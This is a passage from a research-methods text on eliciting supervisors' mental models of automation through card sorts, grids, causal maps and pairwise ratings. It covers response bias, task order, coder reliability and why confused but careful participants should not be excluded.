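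Closed card sorts and causal maps are probably the most prone to response bias of the four methods, because the approved answer is often obvious. A pilot who has seen the wake-up feature behave unexpectedly may still put its card in the pile the manual implies. Grid constructs about the supervisor's own conduct, such as "I check it often / I leave it alone", have the same problem. Pairwise ratings are harder to adjust in this way, because manuals don't specify whether two concepts should be rated 5 or 6.

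Confidentiality should reduce the pressure, provided supervisors believe in it. An outside researcher can store the answers under code numbers, report only group results and explain this before the session starts. In a control room with five operators, however, colleagues may still recognise who said what. The researcher and employer need to agree beforehand what will happen if someone reveals a dangerous belief. For example, they could brief everyone about it without saying who raised it.

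The researcher can also ask two questions, "What does the manual say will happen?" and "What have you seen it do?" If a supervisor always gives the same answer to both, the manual may be right or the supervisor may be cautious. Comparing the answers with how the system has been observed to behave can help to show which.

Behaviour can be misinterpreted too. In one of the heating interviews, a woman reported frequent changes to the thermostat at weekends, the pattern Kempton expected of people who think it works like a valve. Her diagram showed that she turned the heating up and her husband turned it down. They disagreed about how warm the house should be, so the pattern was not evidence that they thought the thermostat worked like a valve. A flight recording that shows only when the autopilot changed mode could mislead a researcher in the same way, so an observer should note which pilot made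 each change and ask why.

### Effects of earlier tasks

Evans and colleagues found that task order affected people's answers about driving. Order probably affects grids and freehand maps most, because a list of concepts from an earlier task can supply words that the supervisor would not otherwise have used. Grids and freehand maps should therefore come before any task with a supplied list.

Researchers can counterbalance the remaining tasks by giving them to different supervisors in different orders. Pairwise ratings, a causal matrix and a card sort can be arranged in six orders, so with 24 supervisors, four would follow each order. This prevents a single order from biasing the group's average, but it does not correct an individual's results. To estimate how much an earlier task affects a later one, researchers could have some supervisors do only the later task.

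People's answers to similar tasks can also agree too well when the tasks are done close together. Van den Broek and colleagues decided against testing M-Tool with a paper version of the same task because they expected fishers to reproduce their first map in order to appear consistent. The same wish could inflate agreement between repeated items, so repeats work best when they are far apart and hard to remember.

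### What the analyst adds

Someone has to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing, or whether a remark counts as a causal link. Maps coded from interviews depend most on these judgements, followed by grids from several people whose constructs need merging. Pairwise ratings depend on them least because the software applies one rule to everyone, although the researcher chooses its settings.

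Using a second coder shows how far the results depend on one person's judgement. Revell and Stanton asked two human-factors analysts to classify householders' heating diagrams, then compared the results with their own. The analysts matched them in 11 of 12 judgements about mental models but only 8 of 12 about behaviour. Some of the disagreement came from the coding guide, which led the analysts to treat remarks about comfort as a sign of a valve belief. With so few judgements, the agreement rates are rough, but the comparison revealed a fault in the guide that one coder working alone could have missed. The second coder should not know which supervisors are experienced, because that could affect how generously they interpret unclear remarks.

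Two coders can agree on what the supervisor meant and both be wrong. In the heating interviews, the interviewer therefore went through each part of the finished diagram in her own words. Participants could change the diagram, add a smiley face where it showed what they thought, or add a question mark where they were unsure. The question marks separate firm beliefs from guesses.

Supervisors may approve a causal map out of politeness, or because a link looks plausible once someone has drawn it. A researcher could test for this by changing one or two links in the review copy, seeing whether the supervisor objects, and correcting the links before the session ends.

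### Inconsistent supervisors

Survey researchers often advise excluding careless participants before the analysis. In a study of mental models, this can remove the people researchers most need to find, because confusion about a system also produces inconsistent answers. In the NASA study, excluding every student with low coherence would have removed twice as many from the group with less training as from the other group.

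The woman in the heating interview also gave three incompatible accounts of her thermostat. She described it as a switch that started the boiler when it clicked, as a device that compared the room temperature with the setting, and as a control for the boiler's water temperature. Her session lasted 75 minutes, so she was unlikely to have been rushing. Revell and Stanton treated contradictions like these as a useful sign of an incomplete mental model or an unclear design. They told participants that inconsistencies were normal and advised interviewers not to challenge people with their earlier answers.

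Suppose 10 of 40 supervisors wrongly believe that HOLD protects the aircraft's speed. A consistency check flags eight people, six of whom hold the false belief. If the researcher excludes all eight, 4 of the remaining 32 hold it. The study would report the false belief in 12.5 per cent of supervisors when the true figure is 25 per cent.

Some checks can separate carelessness from confusion better than others.

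| Check | Same answer to everything | Random answers | Careful but confused supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs | passes | usually fails | may fail |
| Decoy concept | passes if every rating is low | usually fails | may fail |
| Coherence | impossible to calculate | usually fails | may fail |
| Instruction such as "rate this pair 2" | usually fails | usually fails | passes |
| Absurd statement | may pass | may pass | passes |

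Only the last two rows require no knowledge of the automation, so they are the fairest grounds for excluding someone. A person answering at random on a seven-point scale would follow one instruction to choose a particular rating one time in seven, and two such instructions one time in 49. The researcher should set the exclusion rule before seeing the results and report the findings with and without the excluded people.

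Supervisors who follow the instructions but contradict themselves should stay in the study. At the end, when the discussion can no longer affect the other tasks, the researcher can show them a few of their conflicting answers and ask what the automation would do in a particular situation. Someone who misread the scale will probably give a clear prediction, while someone who hesitates or changes their prediction probably has no settled belief about what the automation does and may need a briefing before the next shift.
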